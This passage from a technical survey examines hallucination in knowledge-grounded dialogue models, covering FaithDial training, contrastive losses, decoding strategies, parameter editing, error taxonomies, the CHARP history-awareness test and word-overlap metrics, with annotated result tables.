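In the FaithDial evaluation, loss truncation reduced the hallucination rate of T5 trained on WoW from 55.8% to 42.5%. Ordinary training on corrected replies achieved a much lower rate of 23.2%. In one conversation with a user interested in paramedics, a T5 model trained on WoW with loss truncation generated a reply saying that it was a nurse and found hospital work tiring.

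### Contrastive training with InfoNCE

FaithDial contains a faithful reply for many turns where WoW has a hallucinated one, so a model can learn from the contrast. Dziri and colleagues added a second loss, called InfoNCE, to the usual word-prediction loss:

L = −log [ exp(c·x⁺) / Σ exp(c·x′) ]

Here **c** is the vector for the context (the conversation history and the snippet together), and x⁺ is the vector for the faithful reply. The sum runs over every candidate x′, including the faithful reply and up to eight hallucinated ones. The product c·x is larger when the reply's vector points in a similar direction to the context's.

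If there are eight hallucinated candidates and all nine products are equal, the fraction is 1/9 and the loss is about 2.2. If the product for the faithful reply rises to 5 and the others are 0, the fraction is about 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. Training thus moves faithful replies closer to their context and hallucinated ones further from it. Unlike the word-prediction loss, InfoNCE directly penalizes the model for treating a faithful and an unfaithful reply alike.

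Some of the hallucinated candidates are original WoW replies that workers had labelled as hallucinations. To make the others, Dziri and colleagues replaced a verb or a named entity in the correct snippet and gave the altered snippet to a model fine-tuned on WoW. For instance, if a snippet says that a tour ended in Sydney, changing the city to Melbourne should produce a fluent, relevant reply with the wrong city. These replies are harder to recognize as hallucinations than replies about an unrelated topic, so the model has to attend to details.

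*RAC* applies a similar idea to clarifying questions in search. It creates unfaithful questions by mixing a faithful model's word probabilities with those of a much less constrained model. It then uses direct preference optimization, which trains the model to raise the probability of each faithful question relative to its unfaithful counterpart.

The next table gives the results of the FaithDial human evaluation. "Control tokens" refers to CTRL.

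| Training data | Method for T5 | Hallucinated | Cooperativeness | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | Ordinary | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| WoW | Control tokens | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 |
| WoW | Loss truncation | 42.5% | 2.87 | 1.83 |
| FaithDial | Ordinary | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 |
| WoW, then FaithDial | Ordinary | 20.9% | 3.59 | 2.37 |
| FaithDial | Control tokens | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 |
| FaithDial | Loss truncation | 24.2% | 3.59 | 2.03 |
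| FaithDial | InfoNCE | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.60 |

Changing the data reduced hallucination much more than changing the method. Every system trained on FaithDial hallucinated far less than every system trained only on WoW, and the five FaithDial systems were within about four points of one another. Dziri and colleagues mark InfoNCE's hallucination rate as significantly lower than all the others, but this is hard to accept for the 0.9-point gap to control tokens, which is about two replies in 200. InfoNCE's quality scores are better evidence in its favor, but they also need some caution, because the same evaluation reports an average of 0.92 for one system's creative paraphrasing on a scale that starts at 1.

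Training on WoW before FaithDial did no visible harm. If WoW's unsupported replies had a lasting effect, the model trained on both datasets should have done worse than the one trained only on FaithDial. A large noisy dataset may therefore still be useful as a first stage, provided a clean one follows.

### Transfer to the original datasets

A model trained on FaithDial might do well on FaithDial's test conversations just because they resemble its training data. Dziri and colleagues therefore also tested T5 on the original TopicalChat, CMU-DoG and WoW. For each dataset, they compared a model trained on that dataset with one trained only on FaithDial. Three workers rated 200 replies from each model.

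| Test data | Hallucinated, trained on the same dataset | Hallucinated, trained on FaithDial | Cooperativeness, same dataset | Cooperativeness, FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | 71.4% | 41.0% | 3.53 | 3.07 |
| CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 48.4% | 3.43 | 3.29 |
| WoW | 48.0% | 24.2% | 2.96 | 3.54 |

The FaithDial model hallucinated 20 to 30 points less on all three datasets, although it had never trained on TopicalChat's articles or CMU-DoG's films. It had evidently learned a way of using snippets that carried over to new material. For example, when the partner in a CMU-DoG conversation praises Rachel McAdams in *Mean Girls*, the CMU-DoG model replies that it bets the film will win the Oscars. The FaithDial model mentions the screenwriter and the book behind the film, both of which are in the snippet.

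The FaithDial model's cooperativeness was lower on TopicalChat and CMU-DoG. In one TopicalChat conversation, the speakers wonder why a university painted its visitors' locker room pink. The model replies that this is interesting and then moves on to the highest-scoring football game, which is faithful but doesn't address the question. According to the paper's text, engagingness also fell on both datasets, but its table shows a fall only on TopicalChat, from 2.56 to 2.20, and a rise on CMU-DoG, from 1.57 to 2.14.

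The FaithDial model hallucinated about twice as often on CMU-DoG as on WoW, even though the training was identical. Unfamiliar subjects and longer snippets could both have contributed, but their effects cannot be separated in this test.

### Questions the snippet cannot answer

Dziri and colleagues also collected 200 test questions that the snippets did not answer, and three annotators judged whether each reply handled the question appropriately. T5 trained on FaithDial with InfoNCE replied appropriately 83.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for T5 trained on WoW with loss truncation.

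These two systems differ in both data and training method, so the 50-point gap does not isolate the effect of either. The data is the more likely reason. FaithDial contains many admissions of ignorance, whereas WoW's wizards could answer from memory or invent something and seldom said "I don't know". A model trained on their responses is therefore unlikely to learn to say it.

### Why clean data was not enough

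After training on FaithDial, T5 still hallucinated in about a fifth of its replies, several times the 5.6% rate in the dataset itself. Workers labelled 71.4% of the replies in WoW as hallucinated, but T5 trained on WoW hallucinated in only 55.8% of its own. The ratings come from different tasks, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the gaps are large enough to show that a model does not simply reproduce the hallucination rate of its training data. T5 seems to use the snippet more than WoW's workers did, but also to make mistakes that FaithDial's workers rarely made.

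Dziri and colleagues proposed several causes of amplification, of which random sampling, pretraining and exposure bias remain possible. The FaithDial study could not show how much sampling contributed, because all its systems sampled their replies with the same threshold of 0.6.

Results from Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) suggest that the base model and the way it generates replies both matter. In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, they used uncorrected WoW to fine-tune Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google had further trained to follow instructions. They generated replies with beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial replies at each step instead of sampling. Annotators using the AIS rules found 72.3% of the replies attributable, and the failure rate of about 28% is close to that of the T5 trained on FaithDial.

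More lenient annotators cannot fully explain the result, because the same automatic critic flagged 24% of this model's replies to WoW conversations and 58% of the ordinary WoW-trained T5's. Nobody has varied the base model and the decoding separately on the same corrected and uncorrected data. Without that experiment, FaithDial is strong evidence that training on cleaner replies reduces hallucination, but it does not show that a low rate requires them.

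### Decoding

In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, Yang, Si and Lin (2025) tested the effect of sampling more directly. They gave FaithDial conversations and snippets to open chat models and changed only how the models chose each word. With Llama 2 7B, an automatic judge rated 86.9% of replies faithful when the model always took the most likely word. The share fell to 79.7% with nucleus sampling and 75.3% when the model sampled from a fixed number of the most likely words.

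This supports the conjecture that random sampling worsens hallucination, at least for models that have not been fine-tuned on WoW. The effect was much smaller in some other models. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the judge's ratings were 91.9% when the model always chose the most likely word and 91.6% when it sampled from a fixed number of the most likely words. Sampling is a plausible source of some of the remaining errors in T5, but it may not matter much in a stronger model.

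Many newer methods run the model twice at each step, with and without the snippet, and combine the two scores for each possible next word:

score(y) = α · score_with(y) + (1 − α) · score_without(y)

Context-aware decoding, a form of contrastive decoding, multiplies each candidate's score given the knowledge snippet by α, which is set above 1, and subtracts α − 1 times its score without the snippet. Suppose a snippet says that Michael Jordan played 15 seasons, but the model would answer 14 without it. With the snippet, "15" scores 2.0 and "14" scores 2.2. Without it, they score 1.0 and 3.0. At α = 1.5, "15" ends up with 2.5 and "14" with 1.8, so the model favors "15", as the snippet says.

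The drawback is that replies tend to copy the snippet. Yang and colleagues' method, Collaborative Decoding, keeps α between 0 and 1, so it blends in some of the model's ordinary phrasing. It relies more on the snippet when the two sets of predictions diverge, and then favours words closely related to the snippet. On FaithDial with Llama 2 7B, the judge rated 90.8% of its replies faithful, compared with 90.4% for context-aware decoding, but human annotators preferred it for creativity 5.5 times as often.

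Work from 2026 tries to make this kind of decoding more selective or faster. *Accept or Repair* (2026) keeps a model's first answer if the passage supports it and uses contrastive decoding to repair unsupported answers. In *SFAD*, Chen, Wang and Hu (2026) point out that running a model with and without the context doubles the computation. They train a smaller model to draft text that follows the context and have the main model check the draft, adjusting its predictions when the two disagree strongly. They report a 2.48-fold speed-up.

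In *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) raise the scores of words that occur in the source. They tested this on summarization and question answering, not dialogue. It worked poorly when passages contradicted what the model had learned in training. Mistral 7B answered at most 36% of such questions correctly with this method, compared with 74% with an adaptive form of context-aware decoding. The method also has a weakness for dialogue, because a reply can take all its content words from the snippet and still combine them into a false claim.

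### Editing the model's parameters

Daheim and colleagues developed elastic weight removal, which changes the model's parameters. They first fine-tune a model on dialogue as usual, then train a copy further on hallucinated replies. The difference between the two shows how the parameters move when the model learns to hallucinate, so moving them in the opposite direction should reduce hallucination.

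Simple subtraction treats every parameter alike, although some matter much more than others for ordinary conversation. Elastic weight removal weights each one by its importance:

θ′ = (λ₀ f₀ θ₀ − λ₁ f₁ τ) / (λ₀ f₀ + λ₁ f₁)

Here θ₀ is the parameter's value in the ordinary dialogue model, and τ is how much it changed in the hallucinating copy. The factor f₀ estimates the parameter's Fisher information for ordinary replies, and f₁ estimates it for hallucinated replies. Fisher information measures how strongly a small change in the parameter affects the model's predictions. The constants λ₀ and λ₁ set the overall strength. If a parameter doesn't matter for hallucinated replies, f₁ is zero and the parameter stays at θ₀.

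Three graduate students in natural language processing rated the resulting replies:

| System trained on WoW | Attributable | Cooperativeness (1 to 3) | Paraphrasing (1 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 72.3% | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| Control tokens | 85.5% | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| Control tokens and elastic weight removal | 96.8% | 1.50 | 1.08 |

The 96.8% is among the highest faithfulness rates from human annotation reported for a model trained on WoW. About half of the improvement over plain Flan-T5 came from the control tokens, and the replies became less cooperative and closer to copies of the snippet. Daheim and colleagues also tried adding the parameter changes of a model trained on well-paraphrased replies. That version paraphrased slightly more than plain Flan-T5, but only 75.1% of its replies were attributable. When they trained on FaithDial instead, automatic measures showed little or no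 further gain from the method, probably because there was little hallucination left to remove.

Ali and colleagues edit a model without any further training. Their method, designed mainly for models that describe images, compares a model's internal representations of truthful and hallucinated texts. It looks for directions in which the two differ a lot relative to the normal variation among truthful texts, and shrinks the model's output along each direction by a factor of

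(s / (s + d))^α

where *s* is the normal variation, *d* is the variation associated with hallucination and α controls the strength. With α = 1, a direction in which the two are equal keeps half its size. The researchers build this change into the model's existing weights, so replies take no longer to generate.

They tested the edit on FaithDial with Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, which refines a whole reply over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The share of replies that their Claude judge labeled unfaithful fell from 93% to 50%. The share labeled unfaithful by the FaithDial critic fell less, from 92% to 74% in the paper's text and from 85.9% to 75.4% in its table for the full test set. Because the Claude judge also counts broken or repetitive text as hallucination, some of its larger drop may reflect more fluent replies.

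### Writing the knowledge first and citing it

Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues (2021), in *Reason first, then respond*, introduced Knowledge to Response (K2R), in which one model writes a sentence of relevant knowledge and another turns it into a reply. On WoW, the knowledge model could search Wikipedia, and the reply model learned from the sentences the wizards had selected.

Expert annotators judged replies to 100 turns on topics absent from training. They found hallucination in 7% of K2R's replies, 16% of those from a model that searched Wikipedia and replied in a single step, and 64% of those from a model without Wikipedia. With so few replies, the gap between 7% and 16% is borderline evidence that K2R hallucinates less than the single-step model. Annotators rated 53% of K2R's replies as engaging, compared with 66% of the single-step model's. Adolphs and colleagues define hallucination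 as factually inaccurate statements, so their hallucination rates are not comparable with rates of unfaithfulness to a snippet.

Splitting the task makes errors easier to trace because a developer can read the intermediate knowledge sentence. In one test, the researchers replaced this sentence with an invented claim that companies like Starbucks use huskies to deliver hot drinks in the Arctic, and the reply repeated the claim. The reply model was faithful to its input, so the knowledge sentence has to be right. The researchers also trained a version with an adjustable confidence score by sometimes giving it the wrong knowledge and a correspondingly lower score. Raising the score from 0 to 10, its full range, increased the word overlap between the reply and the predicted knowledge from 37.9 to 66.8.

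In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, Pandya (2026) fine-tuned six models to cite their sources with numbered references, using English and Hindi versions of WoW, FaithDial and a customer-service dataset. The reported hallucination rate fell to 0.0% for the Flan-T5 models, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness. The automatic measure gave the smallest Flan-T5 a rate of only 0.5% before any training, and the Flan-T5 models scored only about 0.1 out of 1 on a separate automatic test of consistency with the source. Pandya did not have people check the replies, and recommends human evaluation as a next step.

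## Which kinds of error dominate

Ghaddar and colleagues (2024), citing BEGIN, call unfaithfulness to the given knowledge "a dominant type of hallucination" in information-seeking dialogue. Training on cleaner replies greatly reduced hallucination, but some of the resulting systems copied the snippet or neglected the partner's question.

BEGIN's annotators found that 70.1% of model replies were not attributable to the knowledge snippet. BEGIN does not rank types of error, because its "not attributable" label covers replies that add unsupported information, contradict the snippet or are on another topic. The BEGIN team could not reliably separate these types in a pilot study.

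The wording is also ambiguous, because all hallucination in this field is unfaithfulness by definition. A reader could take the sentence to mean any of these claims:

- most replies are unfaithful to the snippet;
- unfaithfulness is more common than other faults, such as irrelevance;
- most unfaithful replies add something to the snippet and do not contradict it.

### Whether most replies are unfaithful

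Most annotation studies find that the majority of replies are unfaithful when models are fine-tuned on WoW, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat without special training for faithfulness. An early version of BEGIN shows how much this finding depends on the labels. In *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) collected 8,113 replies from GPT-2 and T5 models trained on WoW and sorted them into five categories. The table gives each category's share of the development set, a tenth of the data.

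| Label | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 33.6% | The reply gives Elvis Presley's dates of birth and death, as the snippet does. |
| Hallucination | 32.2% | The snippet says that heavier bowling balls topple more pins. The reply describes what happened when "they first came out in the 70s". |
| Generic | 27.5% | The snippet is about the first car races. The reply says only that this makes the history interesting. |
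| Off-topic | 6.1% | The snippet defines a programming language. The reply says that the United States has the highest population of any country. |
| Contradiction | 0.6% | The snippet says that people often boil broccoli. The reply says that broccoli cannot be boiled. |

Hallucinated, off-topic and contradictory replies add up to only 38.9%. Dziri and colleagues gave the "generic" label priority over "hallucination", but they estimate that 78% of the generic replies may also contain hallucinated information. Including those would raise the total to about 60%. The final version of BEGIN also covers two more datasets, which may explain some of the remaining gap to 70.1%. How annotators label generic replies therefore largely determines whether unfaithful replies are a majority on WoW.

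Chat models that receive the snippet in a prompt, with no training on these datasets, seem to hallucinate less often. In *HalluDial*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave FaithDial conversations and snippets to five models, including Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 labeled 21,706 of the 91,785 replies (23.6%) as hallucinated.

Luo and colleagues also trained a smaller judge on labelled replies from the benchmark and used it to check 11 models. It gave hallucination rates of 2.8% to 10.9% per reply. For the five models that GPT-4 had also judged, the smaller judge's average was about 6%, a quarter of GPT-4's figure under nearly the same conditions. At least one judge is probably far off, so neither rate is reliable as an absolute measurement, though both are well below half.

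A prompted model can still be unfaithful in most of its replies. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) gave Llama 2 13B conversations and snippets from WoW, and two examples of grounded replies. Annotators marked the smallest pieces of text that would have to change to make each reply faithful, and found at least one in 70% of 924 replies. CH-Wang and colleagues chose settings to produce a mixture of hallucinated and grounded replies, so this rate is not typical.

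### Additions and contradictions

The early BEGIN figures seem to settle whether models mostly add to the snippet or contradict it, since hallucinations outnumber contradictions by more than 50 to 1. Dziri and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves. But their scoring procedure could hardly record a contradiction. Annotators rated each reply on several questions, and the researchers then applied these rules in order, stopping at the first that fitted:

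1. The reply is generic or off-topic if the annotator said so.
2. It is a hallucination if it contains personal information, or if the snippet does not support all of its information.
3. It is a contradiction if part of it contradicts the snippet.
4. It is an entailment if the snippet supports all of its information.

In one example, the snippet says that most law schools offer only a three-year programme, but the reply says 10 years. The snippet does not support that reply, so the second rule would label it a hallucination before the third could apply. An annotator could record a contradiction only by rating the same reply as both fully supported and partly contradicted, so the 0.6% figure is best read as a lower limit. Agreement between annotators was also fairly low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.41.

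Two studies of dialogue grounded in knowledge graphs give better counts. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "*Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, written by, Roald Dahl". Both studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on OpenDialKG, a dataset in which pairs of crowd workers chat about subjects such as films, books, music and sport using such triples.

The earlier study, *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021), adapted the terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" to graphs. An extrinsic hallucination introduces something that matches no triple in the part of the graph around the current topic. For example, GPT-2 credited Roald Dahl with *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, which the supplied triples do not mention. An intrinsic hallucination uses entities from the graph but connects them wrongly, as when a reply says Jay Roach produced *Meet the Parents* but the graph records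 a different relationship between them.

Dziri and colleagues sampled 300 replies for each of five decoding methods. Three annotators saw the conversation and the triples, decided whether each reply was hallucinated, and labeled the hallucinated ones extrinsic, intrinsic or both. Their agreement was 0.72.

Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, split the same two types into eight. They had two crowd workers label 200 replies for each of four decoding methods, with a graduate student checking the work. They rejected 21% of the submissions as poor, and agreement on the rest was 0.74.

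The next table gives the percentage of all replies in each category. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word. Top-k sampling draws from a fixed number of the most likely words, in this case probably 20.

| Study | Decoding | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Both | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziri and colleagues | Greedy | 17.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 21.3 |
| Dziri and colleagues | Beam search | 18.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 25.7 |
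| Dziri and colleagues | Nucleus, 0.9 | 25.3 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 31.7 |
| Dziri and colleagues | Nucleus, 0.5 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 33.0 |
| Dziri and colleagues | Top-k | 28.3 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 40.3 |
| Das and colleagues | Greedy | 18.8 | 2.3 | No such label | 21.1 |
| Das and colleagues | Beam search | 17.1 | 3.5 | No such label | 20.6 |
| Das and colleagues | Nucleus, 0.9 | 26.6 | 5.0 | No such label | 31.6 |
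| Das and colleagues | Nucleus, 0.5 | 27.3 | 9.6 | No such label | 36.9 |

Extrinsic hallucinations were the most common with every decoding method. On average, purely extrinsic replies made up 74% of the hallucinated replies in the *Neural Path Hunter* study and 81% in the other study. A new entity similar to the correct one was the most common of the eight subtypes that Das and colleagues defined, accounting for almost half of the hallucinations they counted. Such errors are probably hard for users to notice because the wrong entity looks plausible, as when a reply names a different author who writes the same kind of book.

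The proportions also changed with the decoding method. In the *Neural Path Hunter* study, extrinsic hallucinations were 1.6 times as common with top-k sampling as with greedy decoding, while intrinsic ones were 3.5 times as common. In both studies, nucleus sampling produced slightly more hallucinations at a threshold of 0.5 than at 0.9, even though the lower threshold leaves fewer words to choose from, so more randomness did not always mean more errors.

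On the dataset used in the *Neural Path Hunter* study, most replies from a fine-tuned GPT-2 were faithful, with shares ranging from 55% to 69%.

The training data may explain why additions are so common. Dziri and colleagues found that 54.8% of OpenDialKG's own replies mention entities that neither the conversation nor the nearby triples support. When workers bring up another film they like, they give the model many examples of additions, but they have little reason to contradict a fact they have just read.

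One reason to be careful in applying these counts to replies based on text is that the graph definitions depend on where an entity comes from, not on whether the reply conflicts with the source. In an example from *Neural Path Hunter*, a reply that names Jay Roach as the director of *Titanic* counts as extrinsic because the nearby triples do not connect him with the film. If one of those triples named the real director, the reply would also contradict the graph, and an annotator comparing it with a Wikipedia sentence would probably call it a contradiction.

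The other reason is that annotators may overlook intrinsic errors. Dziri and colleagues say extrinsic hallucinations are often easier to identify because they are so blatant. A contradiction of the text can be as small as one number. In a bowling conversation from the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, the snippet defines a turkey as three strikes in a row, but Llama 2 replies that it takes four.

Additions almost certainly outnumber misused facts in GPT-2's replies on OpenDialKG. They probably do on WoW too, where personal remarks alone account for many additions, but the early BEGIN ratio greatly exaggerates the difference.

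### Unfaithfulness compared with irrelevance

In the 2022 annotations of fine-tuned models, 3.6% of GPT-2's replies on WoW were faithful but uncooperative. This figure may understate how common irrelevance was, because it excludes replies that were both hallucinated and irrelevant. The overlap could be large, since 71% of the off-topic replies in the early version of BEGIN may also have contained hallucinated information.

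When a model has to answer from memory, irrelevance can be about as common as false information. For *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022) asked three experts to label 200 replies that BART had generated for WoW conversations. They found non-factual statements, such as a wrong birthday for a celebrity, in 24% of the replies. Another 27% were irrelevant, as when a user asks how many teams are in the National Football League and the model describes the history of football.

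Sun and colleagues call non-factual replies "intrinsic" and irrelevant ones "extrinsic". Someone comparing papers by these terms alone could easily misread their figures as evidence that contradictions are nearly as common as additions.

Later chat models made relatively more factual errors when they talked from memory. In *DiaHalu*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 talk to each other, one as the user and one as the assistant. They edited the user's side by hand where it did not sound human. Researchers in linguistics and language processing then labelled the assistant's side, with an inter-annotator agreement (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.88.

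Of the 371 conversations that Chen and colleagues call knowledge-grounded, 172 (46%) contained a hallucination, usually a non-factual statement. The models received a topic but no source text, so these statements cannot be classed as additions to a source or contradictions of one. The rate also counts whole conversations of six to ten rounds, so it looks high next to rates for single replies. In the same models' small talk and conversations about everyday tasks, the main faults were incoherence, irrelevance and reliance on a false or unanswerable premise, so the kind of conversation affects which error is most common.

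### Removing the conversation history

None of these studies shows how often a model given a good snippet fails to answer its partner. Ghaddar and colleagues suspected that training on FaithDial made this failure common, because a model can learn to paraphrase the snippet without using the conversation. They tested this by removing the conversation from the model's input.

They used GODEL, a version of T5 trained further on 551 million multi-turn conversations. They fine-tuned it on FaithDial with the full history, then tested it with progressively less. The table compares its replies with the gold response and with the snippet. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning by comparing numerical representations of their words. The last column shows the share of replies flagged by FaithDial's critic, a classifier trained to detect hallucination.

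| History available in the test | BLEU with gold response | BERTScore with gold response | BERTScore with snippet | Flagged by critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15.5 | 70.2 | 80.5 | 0.3% |
| Last three turns | 15.3 | 69.9 | 79.9 | 0.4% |
| Last two turns | 15.1 | 69.9 | 80.6 | 0.3% |
| Last turn | 14.3 | 69.4 | 81.1 | 0.3% |
| None | 13.1 | 66.6 | 82.1 | 0.0% |

Without the conversation, the model still produced replies fairly close to the gold responses, and they were closer to the snippet than its replies with the conversation. The critic flagged none of them, so judged by faithfulness alone, the system does best without the conversation.

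Shortening the history during training made little difference either. When tested on full conversations, a model trained on only the last turn scored 15.0 on BLEU, compared with 15.5 for the model trained on the full history. Only the model trained with no history did much worse. Its BLEU score fell to 11.9, and the critic flagged 8.4% of its replies. After looking at samples, Ghaddar and colleagues suspect that this model treated the conversation as part of the snippet.

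They conclude that the models ignore the conversation history. This is slightly too strong, because removing the last turn lowered BLEU by 1.2 points and BERTScore by 2.8 points, so the model made some use of the history. The test also cannot distinguish a model that is unable to use the history from a dataset that seldom requires it. FaithDial's gold responses mostly paraphrase the snippet, so even a model that used the history perfectly might score only slightly lower without it. Distinguishing these explanations requires questions whose answers depend on what the partner said earlier.

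### A test with a distracting fact

CHARP (Conversation History AwaReness Probing) supplies such questions. Ghaddar and colleagues hired four professional annotators to rewrite examples from FaithDial's validation set so that the partner's last message asked for one specific piece of information. The annotators also rewrote the snippet, in at most 30 words, to include a relevant fact and a distracting one. Only one answer was meant to be valid.

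Each of the 1,080 hard examples has an easy version that differs only in the last message, making 2,160 examples in total. In one hard example, the partner has said that their sister bakes for a shop in France, and now wonders whether she could work in a different country with good opportunities for bakers. According to the snippet, France has 34,000 bakeries, and Germany, where bread is a significant part of the cuisine, has about 10,000. A good reply suggests Germany, but the system has to use the earlier information about where the sister works. In the easy version, the last message includes the words "other than France".

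Other hard examples require the system to work out what a phrase refers to, or to reason about time, place or categories. For instance, the partner might say their favourite colour is red, then ask in the last message which fruit has that colour. The reasoning is simple once the system finds the earlier remark.

Ghaddar and colleagues trained a base-sized Flan-T5, which they call FLAN-base, on FaithDial. It answered the hard baker question by listing the bakeries in both countries. Everything in its reply came from the snippet, but it did not make a suggestion.

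Human annotators assigned the models' replies to the categories in the next table. On a sample of 64 examples from each version, agreement between three annotators ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 (kappa). Three of the systems were trained on FaithDial. The other three received only a prompt with three examples and an instruction not to add information beyond the snippet. "ChatGPT" is GPT-3.5, and Mixtral is an open model from Mistral AI. All figures except those in the last row are for the hard version.

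| Result | FLAN-base, trained | GODEL-base, trained | Llama 2 7B, trained | Llama 2 7B, prompted | Mixtral, prompted | ChatGPT, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers properly | 10% | 13% | 27% | 13% | 64% | 56% |
| Answers, but adds outside information | 0% | 1% | 0% | 37% | 14% | 13% |
| Restates the whole snippet, including the irrelevant part | 49% | 36% | 35% | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Claims not to know, then restates the snippet | 14% | 12% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
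| Restates only the irrelevant part | 20% | 31% | 19% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Combines the two facts into a wrong claim | 7% | 7% | 5% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Other errors, including severe hallucination | 0% | 0% | 1% | 32% | 4% | 12% |
| **Answers properly, easy version** | **23%** | **21%** | **36%** | **26%** | **71%** | **66%** |

FLAN-base never added outside information on the hard questions, but it answered only 10% of them properly. In 69% of cases, it restated the whole snippet or just the irrelevant part. In another 14%, it responded that it didn't know something the snippet contained. It may have learned this from the many admissions of ignorance in FaithDial.

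The scoring is strict, in that a reply repeating both facts from the snippet counts as inadequate even though a reader could often find the answer in it. If such replies counted as adequate, FLAN-base's score on the hard questions would rise from 10% to 59%. The baker example shows why the annotators rejected them. Two bakery counts are a poor response to someone asking where their sister might move.

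FLAN-base failed 77% of the questions in the easy version, where the last message contained everything it needed. Its main problem was therefore choosing between two facts, and fewer of its failures came from not using earlier turns. This complicates Ghaddar and colleagues' interpretation of the results as further evidence that training on FaithDial makes models ignore the conversation.

The difference between the two versions shows how much performance fell when models had to use the history. Among the trained models, FLAN-base lost 13 points, GODEL-base 8 and Llama 2 9. Among the prompted models, Llama 2 lost 13, Mixtral 7 and ChatGPT 10. In absolute terms, models trained on FaithDial were not noticeably worse at using earlier turns than prompted ones. In relative terms, FLAN-base lost far more than Mixtral: over half of its proper answers, compared with a tenth.

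Unfamiliarity is another possible explanation for the low scores. FaithDial's workers wrote replies to convey what was in the snippet, so those replies give a model little training in leaving half of it out. Ghaddar and colleagues say that poor results on the easy version would suggest a mismatch between CHARP and the training data. If that is the cause, adding training examples with distracting facts might fix much of the problem without reducing faithfulness. Ghaddar and colleagues did not test this.

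### The main error under each kind of training

The CHARP categories allow a direct comparison between unfaithful replies and replies that are faithful to the snippet but don't respond to the partner. Replies that add outside information, combine facts wrongly or fall under "other" are mostly unfaithful. Those that restate irrelevant text are unresponsive, and so are needless claims of ignorance, at least under FaithDial's rules.

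| System, hard version | Unfaithful | Faithful but unresponsive | Unfaithful share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-base, trained on FaithDial | 7% | 83% | 8% |
| GODEL-base, trained on FaithDial | 8% | 79% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on FaithDial | 6% | 67% | 8% |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 78% | 9% | 90% |
| Mixtral, prompted | 27% | 9% | 75% |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 34% | 10% | 77% |

The two versions of Llama 2 7B provide the clearest evidence that training determines the main error, because they started from the same chat model. Training on FaithDial cut unfaithful replies from 78% to 6% but raised unresponsive ones from 9% to 67%. Proper answers also rose from 13% to 27%, so the training helped this small model overall. That rise counts against the stronger claim by Ghaddar and colleagues that such training makes language models lose the ability to take the conversation into account.

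After training on FaithDial, the few unfaithful replies that remained on CHARP were also of a different kind. Almost none added outside information. The more common error, found in 5% to 7% of all replies, was to combine the snippet's two facts into a false statement. CHARP's snippets always contain two competing facts, which makes this error more likely, so the pattern may not hold for ordinary FaithDial conversations.

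The low rate of unfaithfulness may not carry over either. In the FaithDial team's human evaluation, T5 trained on the same data hallucinated in 23.2% of its replies to ordinary test conversations. That team used an older base model and sampled its replies, whereas Ghaddar and colleagues used beam search. Both differences should favour the newer systems. But the gap between trained and prompted models on CHARP is so large that a somewhat higher rate would not reverse it.

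Models fine-tuned on the original, uncorrected datasets have not been tested on CHARP, so the evidence about them comes from the earlier annotations. Their main error is very probably unsupported additions, given how often crowd workers made such additions in the training data. CTRL trained on WoW is an exception, because its control tokens had an effect similar to training on FaithDial, and it gave more uncooperative replies than hallucinated ones.

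For the prompted models, adding outside information was the most common error in both versions of CHARP, even though the prompt prohibited it. Many of these additions came with a correct answer. Mixtral answered the hard question in 78% of its replies and ChatGPT in 69%, counting those with extra information. The overall balance of error types is less certain because the "other" category includes replies that were merely detached from the question. Without that category, clearly unfaithful replies still make up 64% of Mixtral's errors but only half of ChatGPT's.

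## Whether automatic measures detect unfaithfulness

Most of the error rates in the previous sections come from people comparing each reply with its snippet. This is slow and expensive, so researchers often use automatic measures instead. Older ones mostly measure how much wording a reply shares with the snippet. Recent language models can work better, but how closely their ratings match people's depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the test data.

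### How each kind of measure works

Word-overlap measures count the words that a reply shares with the snippet. Precision is the share of the reply's words that occur in the snippet, and recall is the share of the snippet's words that occur in the reply. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a model trained on WoW. According to the 16-word snippet, coffee is "slightly acidic" and, because of its caffeine, "has a stimulating effect on humans". The model replies, "coffee is very acidic. it has stimulating effects on humans." Seven of the reply's ten words occur in the snippet, so precision is 7/10, recall is 7/16 and F1 is 0.54. Changing "very" to "slightly" would correct the mistake but raise F1 only to 0.62. A faithful paraphrase such as "its caffeine perks people up" would score 0.19, about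 a third of the wrong reply's score. BLEU and ROUGE-L also count shared words, though they take word order into account.

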